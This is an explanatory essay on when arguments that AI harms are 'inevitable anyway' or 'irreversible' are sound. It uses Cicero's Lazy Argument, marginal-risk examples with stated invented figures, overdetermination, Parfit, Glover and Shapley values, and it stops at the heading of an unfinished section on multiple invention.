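# When arguments from inevitability or irreversibility are sound in AI risk debates

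## The two arguments and what would make them sound

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), people often defend a disputed decision with one of two arguments that it makes no difference. The inevitability argument is that because something will happen anyway, doing it oneself adds no harm. The irreversibility argument is that because nobody can undo something, further action of the same kind adds no harm, or that restraint is now pointless. Executives and legislators have used both arguments about AI, and philosophers have debated a closely related version of the inevitability argument for more than two thousand years.

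Dario Amodei stated the first argument briefly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. By September 2026, several chief executives of such companies were calling for a slowdown, as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported. The second argument is commonly expressed as a metaphor. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms were published and anyone could send the software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach,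 2026), a study of those hearings, classifies both remarks under the belief that AI is inevitable, which shows how easily the two arguments are conflated in speech.

A model has open weights when its developer makes its learned parameters available for download, after which the developer cannot recall them. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* named Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as the most powerful examples up to that point in 2026. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as refusals of dangerous requests, monitoring, access limits and protection of the weights. Some safeguards work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* explains that the company can block a user who breaks its rules there, whereas anyone can download an open model anonymously.

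### The inevitability argument, premise by premise

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound when the premises are also true. To be valid, the inevitability argument needs more premises than its users usually state:

1. The outcome will occur even if the actor abstains.
2. It will occur by about the same date.
3. It will occur in about the same form and amount.
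4. The actor's own act has no other effects that matter.
5. Therefore the act costs nothing.

Together, the premises amount to the counterfactual claim that everything relevant to harm would have been the same if the actor had chosen otherwise.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that helps people break into computers. If nobody else would release such a model, the developer's release causes the break-ins. If a rival would release one nine months later, the developer's release adds nine months of break-ins and takes away nine months of preparation from the people who repair software. Or the rival might release in the same week, but only to customers it had vetted. The harm would differ even though such a model would exist either way. Amount matters too, since two freely available models may reach more attackers than one. Even if the rival's release matched in date,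 form and amount, the developer's release could still frighten three other firms into hurrying their own, or persuade a legislature that the question is settled. Any one of these differences is enough to invalidate the inference that the release does no additional harm.

The word "about" in the premises allows for differences of degree. If the rival would follow a week later, the right conclusion is that the action adds a week's worth of harm, which may be very little, and a defender who claims only that has a good argument. The amount of added harm depends on replaceability (the degree to which someone else would do the same thing) and is expressed as marginal risk (the risk with the action minus the risk in a chosen baseline).

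Amodei's sentence addresses whether the outcome would occur anyway and, with "nearly as fast", when. It does not address the outcome's form or side effects. Amodei's essay concludes that stopping or substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable", which is a claim about feasibility. It does not conclude that building the technology has no downsides. The two conclusions need different support, so a reader who sees the sentence elsewhere should check which one the speaker is drawing. Some people also think it is wrong to take part in a harm even when doing so does not increase it, and a sound version of the five lines above would not address that view.

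### Eventually, or by a given date

Of the four premises, the date is probably the easiest to overlook, because the word "inevitable" doesn't specify one. Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability* that the word covers the whole future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen over so long a period. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti objects to the step from "machines will probably surpass us within a million years" to "so we should build such machines today", and compares it to reasoning that since I will die some day, I may as well die now.

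Both senses appear within a few lines of Amodei's essay. Amodei writes that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or arguably from the control of fire. That is a claim about what happens eventually. Even if true, it doesn't support the premise about dates, since fire preceded the transistor by a very long time. Only the phrase "nearly as fast" supports that premise. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI company leaders, describes a related habit of presenting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) as the next in a sequence of historical ages. Presented that way, its arrival no longer looks like the result of recent investment decisions, and readers are less likely to ask when it will happen and whose decisions will bring it about.

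Borretti makes "inevitable" more precise by adding a time limit, calling an event "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. This is an improvement because other people can check a dated claim, though Borretti goes on to reject the dated claims about superintelligence as well. But n-inevitability is still slightly weaker than what the argument needs. If a capability is 5-inevitable, it will exist within five years whatever a given company does, yet a company that builds it this year may have brought it forward by four years. The argument's defender has to show that the capability would arrive at about the same time with or without the company.

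### The Lazy Argument

A forecast can be dated and correct and still not show that anyone's choice makes no difference. Cicero's *De Fato* (*On Fate*), a dialogue of 44 BC, reports the classic example of this mistake, an argument against calling a doctor. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you will not, whether or not you call one. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the *argos logos*, the idle or lazy argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing. Cicero adds that the argument does not even need fate, since "you are fated to recover" can be replaced with "it has always been true that you will recover" without changing the rest of the reasoning.

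Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, so he disputed the words "whether or not" rather than the forecast. He argued that some outcomes will come about whatever anyone does, but others are fated only together with the acts that bring them about. If Laius is fated to have a son, it does not follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, if the patient will recover, the recovery may be fated along with the visit to the doctor and come about through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* makes the point with a counterfactual, noting that "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true even when a recovery is already determined.

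Cicero's example of a simple outcome is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls the example inapt, because the day of Socrates' death depends on what Socrates does. A much better example is that Socrates will die at some time. So the difference between an outcome happening eventually and happening on a given date was already a problem in the ancient sources.

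Nobody can wrestle without an opponent, but patients sometimes recover without a doctor, as Hildebrandt (2022) notes in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*. Hildebrandt therefore reads Chrysippus's reply as covering every cause that is needed in the case at hand, not only what such an outcome always requires. A doctor may be useless to a particular patient, but Chrysippus shows that one cannot learn this from the forecast of recovery alone. Similarly, the reply shows that "this will happen" is the wrong kind of evidence that an AI company's decision doesn't matter, but it does not prove that the decision does matter.

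The mistake is hardest to see in a forecast that takes for granted that everyone will carry on as they are. Let P be the probability that some dangerous capability exists by 2030, q the probability that a certain company keeps building, a the probability of the capability if the company builds, and b the probability if it stops. Then

P = qa + (1 − q)b.

With invented figures of q = 0.98, a = 0.99 and b = 0.20, P is about 0.97. A forecaster would be right to call the capability nearly certain, even though the company's choice to build raises the probability from 20% to 99%. The inevitability argument requires a and b to be close, and a high P gives almost no information about b when everyone expects the company to keep building. If the company then cites the forecast as its reason to continue, it is treating its own future conduct as a fact about the outside world.

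Legislators can do this too. Leach quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, chair of the Senate subcommittee, answering experts who wanted a pause in AI development: "I don't think it's going to happen." This may have been an excellent prediction, but whether a pause happens depends partly on what senators do, so he could not use the prediction to decide whether to work for one. Fisher and Severini (2025) also observe in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will transform society creates competitive pressure to get there first. To that extent, the forecast comes true because people believe it, and Fisher and Severini place a heavy burden of argument on those who make it.

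Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian critic of the Stoics, added a consideration about the consequences of being wrong. In Hildebrandt's reconstruction, if everything is determined and you falsely believe that you have a choice, you lose nothing, because you do what you were always going to do. If some things are up to you and you falsely believe that they are not, you may fail to do things you should have done. This asymmetry only partly applies to AI, because a company that wrongly thinks its abstention matters loses income and whatever good it would have done with the product. Alexander's comparison is a reason to weigh both errors, and which is worse will vary from case to case.

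### The irreversibility argument, premise by premise

The irreversibility argument is shorter:

1. Nobody can undo the earlier step.
2. The next step adds nothing to the harm of the earlier one.
3. Therefore the next step costs nothing, and holding back gains nothing.

People who use it tend to argue at length for the first line and leave out the second. For example, once Anna has told Ben a secret, nobody can make him forget it. If Carl then tells Ben the same secret, he adds nothing, and the argument is sound. If Carl tells a newspaper instead, the first disclosure is just as irreversible, but the harm is much larger. So the fact that nobody can undo something does not show that nobody can make it worse.

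The first line is still needed, though, because repeating a reversible step can remove the chance to reverse it. Suppose Anna wrote the secret in a letter that Ben has not opened yet. She could still take the letter back. A second letter with the same contents would matter even though it repeats the first, because taking back the first would no longer keep the secret from Ben.

We can sometimes change the consequences of a fact we can't change. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of Aristotle, a person bleeding from a wound can't change the fact that they are bleeding right now, but they may still be able to affect whether they bleed to death. The same is often true of technologies. Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, recalls that smartphones and social media came to seem a fact of life, until evidence of harm to teenagers led school districts across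 the United States to ban phones. Smartphones still existed, but the bans changed where and when children used them, which had been a good part of the worry.

### The same premises, opposite conclusions

People who agree that an outcome is inevitable or irreversible may still draw opposite practical conclusions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds deterministic language in three camps that want very different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction, describes a path to catastrophe and demands drastic intervention. The investor Marc Andreessen treats market-driven progress as inevitable and welcomes it. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities resist. MIRI and DAIR are claiming that harm is inevitable unless people act. Such warnings encourage action,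 whereas a claim that nothing anyone does will matter discourages it.

Inevitability can also be a reason to prepare. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the company's work a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Amodei's essay similarly proposes slowing authoritarian countries' access to chips, to give democracies a buffer of a few years in which to build more carefully. This reasoning is coherent because it assumes that the outcome will occur but not that its form is fixed. If every detail were settled, preparing would be pointless. But a company whose participation can make the outcome better can presumably also make it worse, for instance by bringing the date forward. It therefore can't claim that its participation does no harm, and has to argue that the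 good effects outweigh the bad. Borretti makes a different complaint about preparation, that people who are sure superintelligence is coming look for ways to make it go well and never ask whether they could prevent it.

The reversal is sharper with irreversibility, because it depends on whether the step has already been taken. "Nobody can undo it" sounds like permission when said of a past step, but it is a reason to wait when nobody has taken the step yet. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology first appears, and less as equipment, investment and habit become fixed around it. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that if being proved right afterwards will help nobody, slowing down is the right decision, however hard it is in practice. On open weights,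 *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for the ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse alongside openness. A developer that cannot recall its weights has an obvious reason to want that ability in place before release.

Waiting to release a model also delays its benefits. Microsoft (2026), in a letter on open-weight models, argued that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector of the economy. Irreversibility is a reason to wait, but it has to be weighed against the benefits of going ahead, and the strength of that reason depends on how much people could expect to learn in the meantime.

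## How to estimate what one actor's choice changes

Both arguments depend on a comparison between two worlds, one in which the actor goes ahead and one in which the actor abstains. Marginal risk puts a number on the difference. For a developer deciding whether to release a model,

marginal risk = R(release) − R(abstain),

where R is the expected harm: the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added up.

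This fits the usual definition of risk, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. One limit the paper suggests for AI companies is a maximum rise, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals will use a system to cause a given amount of damage. Applying that limit requires choosing a baseline to measure the rise from. The paper also cites a US aviation rule under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion flight-hours. A manufacturer can check whether its aircraft meets that limit without comparing it to other aircraft.

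Most of the difficulty is in estimating the formula's baseline, R(abstain). The estimate has to reflect what the world would be like if the developer abstained, including what rivals, customers and legislators would then do differently. That world may not resemble today's or the one forecasters now expect.

### Five developers

Suppose Firm A has trained a model with a dangerous new capability and could release it today. Four other developers may each release the same capability within a year, independently, with probability 0.3. The chance that all four hold back is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so somebody else releases with probability 0.76. Harm starts with the first release and runs at one unit a month until defences are ready at month 24. Further releases add nothing. If any rival releases, it does so at month 6. (All these figures are invented.)

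If Firm A releases now, the harm is 24 units. If it abstains, there is still a 0.76 chance of 18 months of harm at one unit per month, so the expected harm is about 13.7 units. Releasing therefore adds about 10.3 units, or 43% of the total, even though another company will probably release anyway.

Of the 10.3 units, 5.76 come from the 24% of cases where no rival releases and Firm A causes all 24 months of harm. The other 4.56 come from the 76% of cases where a rival does release and Firm A causes only the first six months. So a large part of the difference comes from cases in which the inevitability argument's first premise is true but its premise about dates is false.

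The remaining 57% of the harm is replaceable, meaning that on average, that much would happen without Firm A. The idea is familiar from career advice (MacAskill 2013, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*), because someone else usually takes a job that one person turns down.

Two mistaken baselines can distort the estimate. A critic might compare release with the world today, where nobody has released the capability and the harm is zero. Firm A then seems to add all 24 units, as if it had no rivals. A defender might compare release with a forecast. If forecasters think Firm A is 90% likely to release, the expected harm is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 13.68, or about 22.97 units, so releasing seems to add only 1.03. But Firm A's choice still changes the expected harm by 24 − 13.68 = 10.32 units. In general, using the forecast as a baseline multiplies the marginal risk by 1 − q, where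 q is the forecast probability that the firm releases. Release therefore appears less harmful when people are more confident it will happen, which repeats the mistake of the Lazy Argument.

### Changing the assumptions

Let P be the probability that some rival releases, d the delay in months before it does, and T the number of months that harm would run after an immediate release. Then the marginal risk is

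(1 − P)T + Pd.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Harm if Firm A releases is 24 units in every row.

| Assumption | Harm if Firm A abstains | Marginal risk | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13.7 | 10.3 | 43% |
| Each rival releases with probability 0.1 | 6.2 | 17.8 | 74% |
| Each rival releases with probability 0.5 | 16.9 | 7.1 | 30% |
| Each rival releases with probability 0.9 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 25% |
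| Rival release comes at month 1 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 27% |
| Rival release comes at month 12 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 62% |
| Either all four rivals release (probability 0.3) or none do | 5.4 | 18.6 | 78% |
| Abstaining lowers each rival's probability to 0.2 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 56% |
| Abstaining raises each rival's probability to 0.4 | 15.7 | 8.3 | 35% |
| Defences take 24 months from the first release | 18.2 | 5.8 | 24% |

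Greater confidence that rivals will release helps the defender only up to a point. Even if each rival has a 0.9 probability of releasing, which makes at least one rival release practically certain, Firm A still causes a quarter of the harm because its release brings the harm forward by six months. Its share falls to about 5% only if a rival release is 99% likely and would come within a month. Some real cases may meet that standard.

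The row with the largest share keeps each rival's probability at 0.3 but drops the assumption that the rivals decide independently. If all four will release or hold back depending on the same regulator's ruling, the chance that at least one releases is only 0.3. Real developers use similar methods and face many of the same laws and customers, so multiplying their separate chances of holding back, as the original example does, probably overstates the chance that any of them will release.

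Firm A's decision can also make its rivals more or less likely to proceed. They might take its restraint as a sign that the danger is real, or feel less pressure to hurry, but they might also see an empty market and rush to fill it. A shift of 0.1 in each rival's probability changes Firm A's share by 8 to 13 percentage points. Even the direction of the shift is hard to know without looking at how those firms have behaved before.

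The last row concerns the people preparing defences. In the original example they are ready at month 24 whatever happens, so a six-month delay removes six months of harm. If they start work only when somebody releases the capability, a delay postpones the harm without reducing it, and abstaining helps only if no rival ever releases the capability. Lead time (the period before others reach a capability that one developer already has) is worth much more if somebody uses it to prepare defences.

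Because the inputs are guesses, a range is more honest than a single figure. Koessler and colleagues call present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and recommend using them to inform decisions but not to settle them. They also warn that thresholds based on risk estimates may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. A company can easily lower its estimate of its own marginal risk by assigning higher probabilities to its rivals. Raising each rival's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts Firm A's share from 43% to 30%, and no test of Firm A's model would reveal the change.

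### When everybody releases

Now suppose all five developers release on the same day. Under the but-for test, an actor's conduct causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Removing any one of the five releases would still leave 24 units of harm, so each developer's but-for contribution is zero, and the contributions sum to zero even though the total harm is 24 units. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when several actors would each be enough to cause an outcome, so no single one makes the difference. Courts face a version of this problem when a worker has inhaled asbestos from several companies.

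The problem is serious for anyone who judges acts only by what they change. Kagan (2011) describes the standard consequentialist analysis, on which an act was wrong if the results would have been better had the person acted differently. None of the five developers acted wrongly by that test.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of defence in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who accepts that it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but takes a job developing them because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover, who judges actions only by their consequences, thinks the argument is very hard for people with that view to refute. He answers that people who use it usually haven't counted all the consequences.

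People sometimes mistake a difference too small to notice for no difference at all. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits have moral doubts. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers still lose all their food, but each bandit has a clear conscience because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, we should count each act as a fraction of the noticeable harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold, as in an election, where a surplus vote doesn't change the winner.

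So we need to know which kind of harm a model release causes. The example above treats it as a sharp threshold, where the first release does all the damage. Suppose instead that each extra release adds 0.1 units a month, perhaps because it reaches a few attackers whom the others missed. Five simultaneous releases then cause 33.6 units over 24 months and four cause 31.2, so each developer's but-for contribution is 2.4 units, which is more than zero but far less than an equal share.

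Other consequences are indirect. If the scientist refuses the weapons job on principle, the refusal may have a small influence on what colleagues find acceptable, and the scientist can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. The rival candidates would probably not have refused on principle, so these effects depend on the scientist's refusal. The scientist could also do more useful research elsewhere. Glover pays special attention to spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many do it next, as when each person who sells a falling currency gives others a reason to sell. Either a release or restraint by one developer could start a spiral among its rivals.

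Glover admits that this answer offers no guarantee, since a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and no other job prospects might have better reasons to take the post than to refuse it. He also rejects the complaint that it is unfair to leave others to do their part. He argues that not voting doesn't make voting harder for anyone else, whereas the others must push harder when one person stops pushing a car. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes on the paper, replies that people who object to unfairness think it is bad whether or not it burdens anyone.

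### What we together do

Derek Parfit gave a different answer in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the outcome worse, given what the other does. Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly, and proposes that an act that harms no one can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

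This requires a rule for who belongs to the set. Parfit defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes Fred Astaire, who did nothing, even though Parfit would have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. If five developers release simultaneously, the group includes all five, because any one release is enough to cause the harm.

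When one act comes first, who belongs to the group under this definition can depend on why the second person acts. In two of Parfit's cases, X has already tricked the victim into drinking a deadly poison when Y kills the victim painlessly. If Y would have killed the victim anyway, X and Y are both in the group. But if Y acts only because the victim is about to die, and saves somebody else by doing so, X alone is the group. By this reasoning, a developer that releases only because a rival already has may not belong to the group that did the harm. If the developer would have released anyway, it does belong, and the rival's release does not excuse it.

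Parfit himself saw that the definition does not always pick out a single smallest group. If five people stand on a platform to raise trapped miners in a lift, and the weight of four would be enough, then any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by staying away, which makes ten equally small groups. The same problem would arise in AI if a harm required several releases, but fewer than actually occurred.

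Other critics object to the idea itself. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) considers a case in which everyone else is certain to cause the harm, and says that excusing the one remaining person is "the plainly correct verdict". It argues that the fault lies with the people determined to do harm, and that gestures of cooperation are pointless if nobody will answer them. This is probably the best defence of the but-for test, but it depends on certainty about what everyone else will do, and the developers in the original example are far from certain.

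Another objection is that Parfit contradicts himself. Earlier in the same chapter, he denies that taking part in a joint achievement earns a person a share of it. Eggleston argues that Parfit's appeal to groups nonetheless makes mere participation matter morally. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, defends Parfit by arguing that an act can be causally related to a particular harm without adding to the amount of harm, as each of the two shots is. He thinks this relation can make the act wrong without giving any value to participation as such.

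By the time of *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) had given up the appeal to groups. He writes that "we never need to appeal to these effects", and goes back to judging single acts. He distinguishes what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right on the evidence we have, and says that only the second can guide a decision. If five developers are about to release, none can reduce the harm alone. Parfit calls this kind of position a flat valley, because a step by one person leads neither up nor down. But if a developer loses nothing by holding back, doing so can't make things worse, and it will make them better if enough others also hold back.

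Suppose Firm A thinks there is a 5% chance that the other four will all hold back. Abstaining then prevents 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 units of expected harm. Firm A should abstain if it would lose less than the equivalent of 1.2 units by doing so. Otherwise, the effects of abstaining don't justify it. If there is no chance that the others will hold back, Parfit thinks the remaining question is why each person acted, which bears on blame.

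He also considers what happens before the act. If two gunmen agree to shoot together, and neither would have shot without the other's agreement, the death was not yet overdetermined when they agreed. Each made it more likely by agreeing, and agreeing was wrong because of that effect. Developers who reach the same release date without any agreement may have done something similar. If each hurried because it saw the others preparing, then each firm's preparations made a difference, even if its release did not. So a developer that defends its release as overdetermined should be able to show that the release was already redundant when it committed to it, and not only on release day.

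### Dividing the harm with Shapley values

Some people prefer to replace the but-for test with a rule that always divides the whole outcome among the actors. The best-known is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. If the five developers join a line in random order, a developer's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the harm from those already in the line. The first developer adds 24 units and the others add nothing. Each developer comes first in one fifth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 24/5, or 4.8 units.

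In general, for n actors, let v(S) be the outcome when only the members of a group S act. The Shapley value of actor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is a but-for comparison, so the Shapley value is an average of many but-for comparisons against different backgrounds.

The shares can be unequal. If Firm A releases today and all four rivals follow at month 6, Firm A adds 24 units when it comes first in the line and 6 units otherwise. Averaged over all possible orders, its share is 9.6 units, and each rival's is 3.6. Under the but-for test, Firm A would be assigned 6 units and each rival none, leaving 18 of the 24 units unassigned.

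Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* for using these values instead of simple counterfactuals. If Newton had not invented calculus, Leibniz would still have done so, and vice versa, so by the but-for test neither contributed anything. Shapley values give each of them half the credit. Sempere also imagines ten people who replicate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, and make it freely available. The first to do so causes all ten million units of damage. Each of the ten has a counterfactual effect of zero and a Shapley value of one million units of damage. Mathematically, the Shapley value is the only rule with four attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, equivalent actors get equal shares, actors who never change anything get nothing, and the values for two separate outcomes can be added together.

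Sempere recommends that people choose their actions by Shapley value. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If each expects the other to give to P, each sees a counterfactual effect of 15 units from giving to P and only 10 from giving to Q or R. Both therefore give to P and produce 15 units, when funding Q and R would have produced 20. The Shapley value for each of them is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q or R, so choosing by Shapley value leads them to fund Q and R.

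Now suppose that Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. If Alice completes P, the world gains 15 units. If she follows the Shapley values and funds Q, it gains 10. The Shapley rule worked in the first case because both choices were still open and both people used the rule. It goes wrong once one choice is fixed. Parfit's draft discusses cases with this structure as coordination problems, solved by predicting what the other person will do and, ideally, settling on the best joint plan.

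Parfit rejected a simple form of the same rule in 1984. In his example, four people are enough to save a hundred miners, and a fifth could save ten other people elsewhere without help. If the fifth joins the four, dividing the credit equally gives each of the five twenty lives, which is more than ten. A fifth person who maximised that credit would join, and the other ten people would die needlessly. Each rescuer's Shapley value would also be twenty, so the same objection applies to it too.

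The same thing can happen with harm. Suppose four rivals have already released, and Firm A's version would add no harm but would bring 3 units of benefit that nobody else could provide. Releasing would give Firm A a Shapley share of 4.8 units of harm, so a firm that minimised its share would stay out. The total harm would still be 24, and the world would lose the 3 units of benefit. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide a bill or assign credit and blame afterwards, and they prevent all five developers from claiming no responsibility. But they are not enough for deciding what to do next. To decide, Firm A needs the marginal risk, including the chance that its choice will influence the others.

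### The symmetry test

If someone else would cause the harm anyway, someone else would often supply the benefit too, so a fair estimate has to apply the same test to both.

Suppose the model in the original example also brings benefits worth 0.8 units a month over the same 24 months, or 19.2 units in all. If Firm A abstained, a rival would supply these benefits from month 6 with probability 0.76, as with the harm. Firm A's marginal benefit is therefore 43% of 19.2, or about 8.3 units. Its marginal harm is 10.3, so releasing does about 2 units more harm than good. Firm A would wrongly report a net gain of 8.9 if it subtracted its marginal harm from the total benefit.

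When a release's harms and benefits are equally replaceable, replaceability reduces the actor's effect on both by the same proportion. This makes the decision matter less, but it can't turn a harmful release into a beneficial one. To argue that replaceability makes the release beneficial, its defender has to show that the benefits are harder to replace than the harms.

Firm A sometimes provides benefits that its rivals would not. It might include safeguards that they would leave out, or publish research that they would keep secret. Firm A also gains revenue that it would not get from a rival's sales, but other people may not give that private benefit much weight. Critics make the same mistake in reverse if they blame Firm A for all 24 units of harm but dismiss the benefits because another company would have provided them.

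In an example of Parfit's that involves only benefits, a person can save either J's life or K's arm. Somebody else will certainly save J, but nobody else can save K's arm. Saving J would ordinarily count as the greater benefit, but Parfit argues that the person should ignore that benefit when deciding and save the arm. Sempere makes a similar observation about hiring. If seven qualified people apply for a valuable post, none of them makes a counterfactual difference by filling it. An engineer who joins an AI company because "someone else would do the job anyway" should therefore not also take credit for everything good the job achieves, unless the engineer would do it differently from the next applicant.

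### Acts that are wrong even when replaceable

Some people would refuse to release the model even if they were sure that it made no difference. Glover calls this outlook the Solzhenitsyn principle, after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person's simple step is to take no part in the lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world. Bernard Williams defended the view philosophically. In his best-known example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams thought the visitor probably shouldn't find the choice easy, because it matters who does the killing as well as how many people die.

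Glover objects that a person who refuses keeps clean hands, but others will probably suffer as a result. We can admire the character of someone who couldn't bring themselves to shoot and still think the decision was mistaken. The objection is weaker when refusing makes nothing worse. If Firm A's release adds no harm and no benefit, refusing harms nobody else, and Firm A loses only its own profit.

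Philosophers also disagree about whether taking part in a harm is a sufficient objection by itself. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, examines Wieland and van Oeveren's participation-based account and argues that we first need a reason based on what the individual act can achieve, which other moral considerations can then build on. On Nefsky's view, someone who objects to Firm A's release still has to explain what holding back could accomplish, even if the answer is only a small chance of influencing the other four.

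## The claim that full automation will come whatever anyone chooses

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that AI agents able to replace workers completely are coming whether or not Mechanize builds them. In their view, people can only choose whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about.

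Barnett and colleagues first argue that every technology depends on earlier ones, so nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Civilisations with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, street grids and professional armies, as the Spanish did. They conclude that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now.

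Barnett and colleagues accept that a country can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, as the United States did with nuclear power. But they deny that anyone can restrain a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. Their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries developed despite efforts to stop them. They argue that AI that raises productivity in almost every kind of work would give such an advantage, so a nation that refused it would fall far behind. They also expect companies to eventually prefer AI that replaces workers to AI that assists them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that people should speed up full automation because it would probably do much more good than harm.

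### How often inventors duplicate each other

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Barnett and colleagues cite Merton in support of their view.

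Ogburn and Thomas set out to find duplicates, so their list shows that duplicates are possible but not how common they are, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* Clancy therefore looks at studies that start from a whole population of ideas. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. In structural biology, where almost everyone deposits finished protein models in one database, 2.9% of proteins had independent discoverers. If someone drops an idea and another team has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54% to 67%.

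Important ideas probably attract many more people. If the annual chance of discovery is 10%, the chance that nobody makes it in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is fairly robust, but that the positions of its branches and twigs are not.

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. Potter found parallel efforts for 105 (55%) and parallel successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). These rates are high, but well below the "almost all" that Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, reports from surveys of significant technologies. Potter's 105 also include workable ideas that their inventors probably never built, such as the transistor Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs sought to patent its own. The timeline also lists only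 things that people did invent, so it leaves out any useful inventions that everyone missed.

In a much larger study, *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) selected 12,564 influential papers that had displaced the earlier work they cited most. They treated papers that displaced the same work as multiple discoveries, such as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's reformulations of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. This method probably counts too many multiple discoveries, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs may be inevitable, but that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape "how and when" they happen.

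### The years between duplicates

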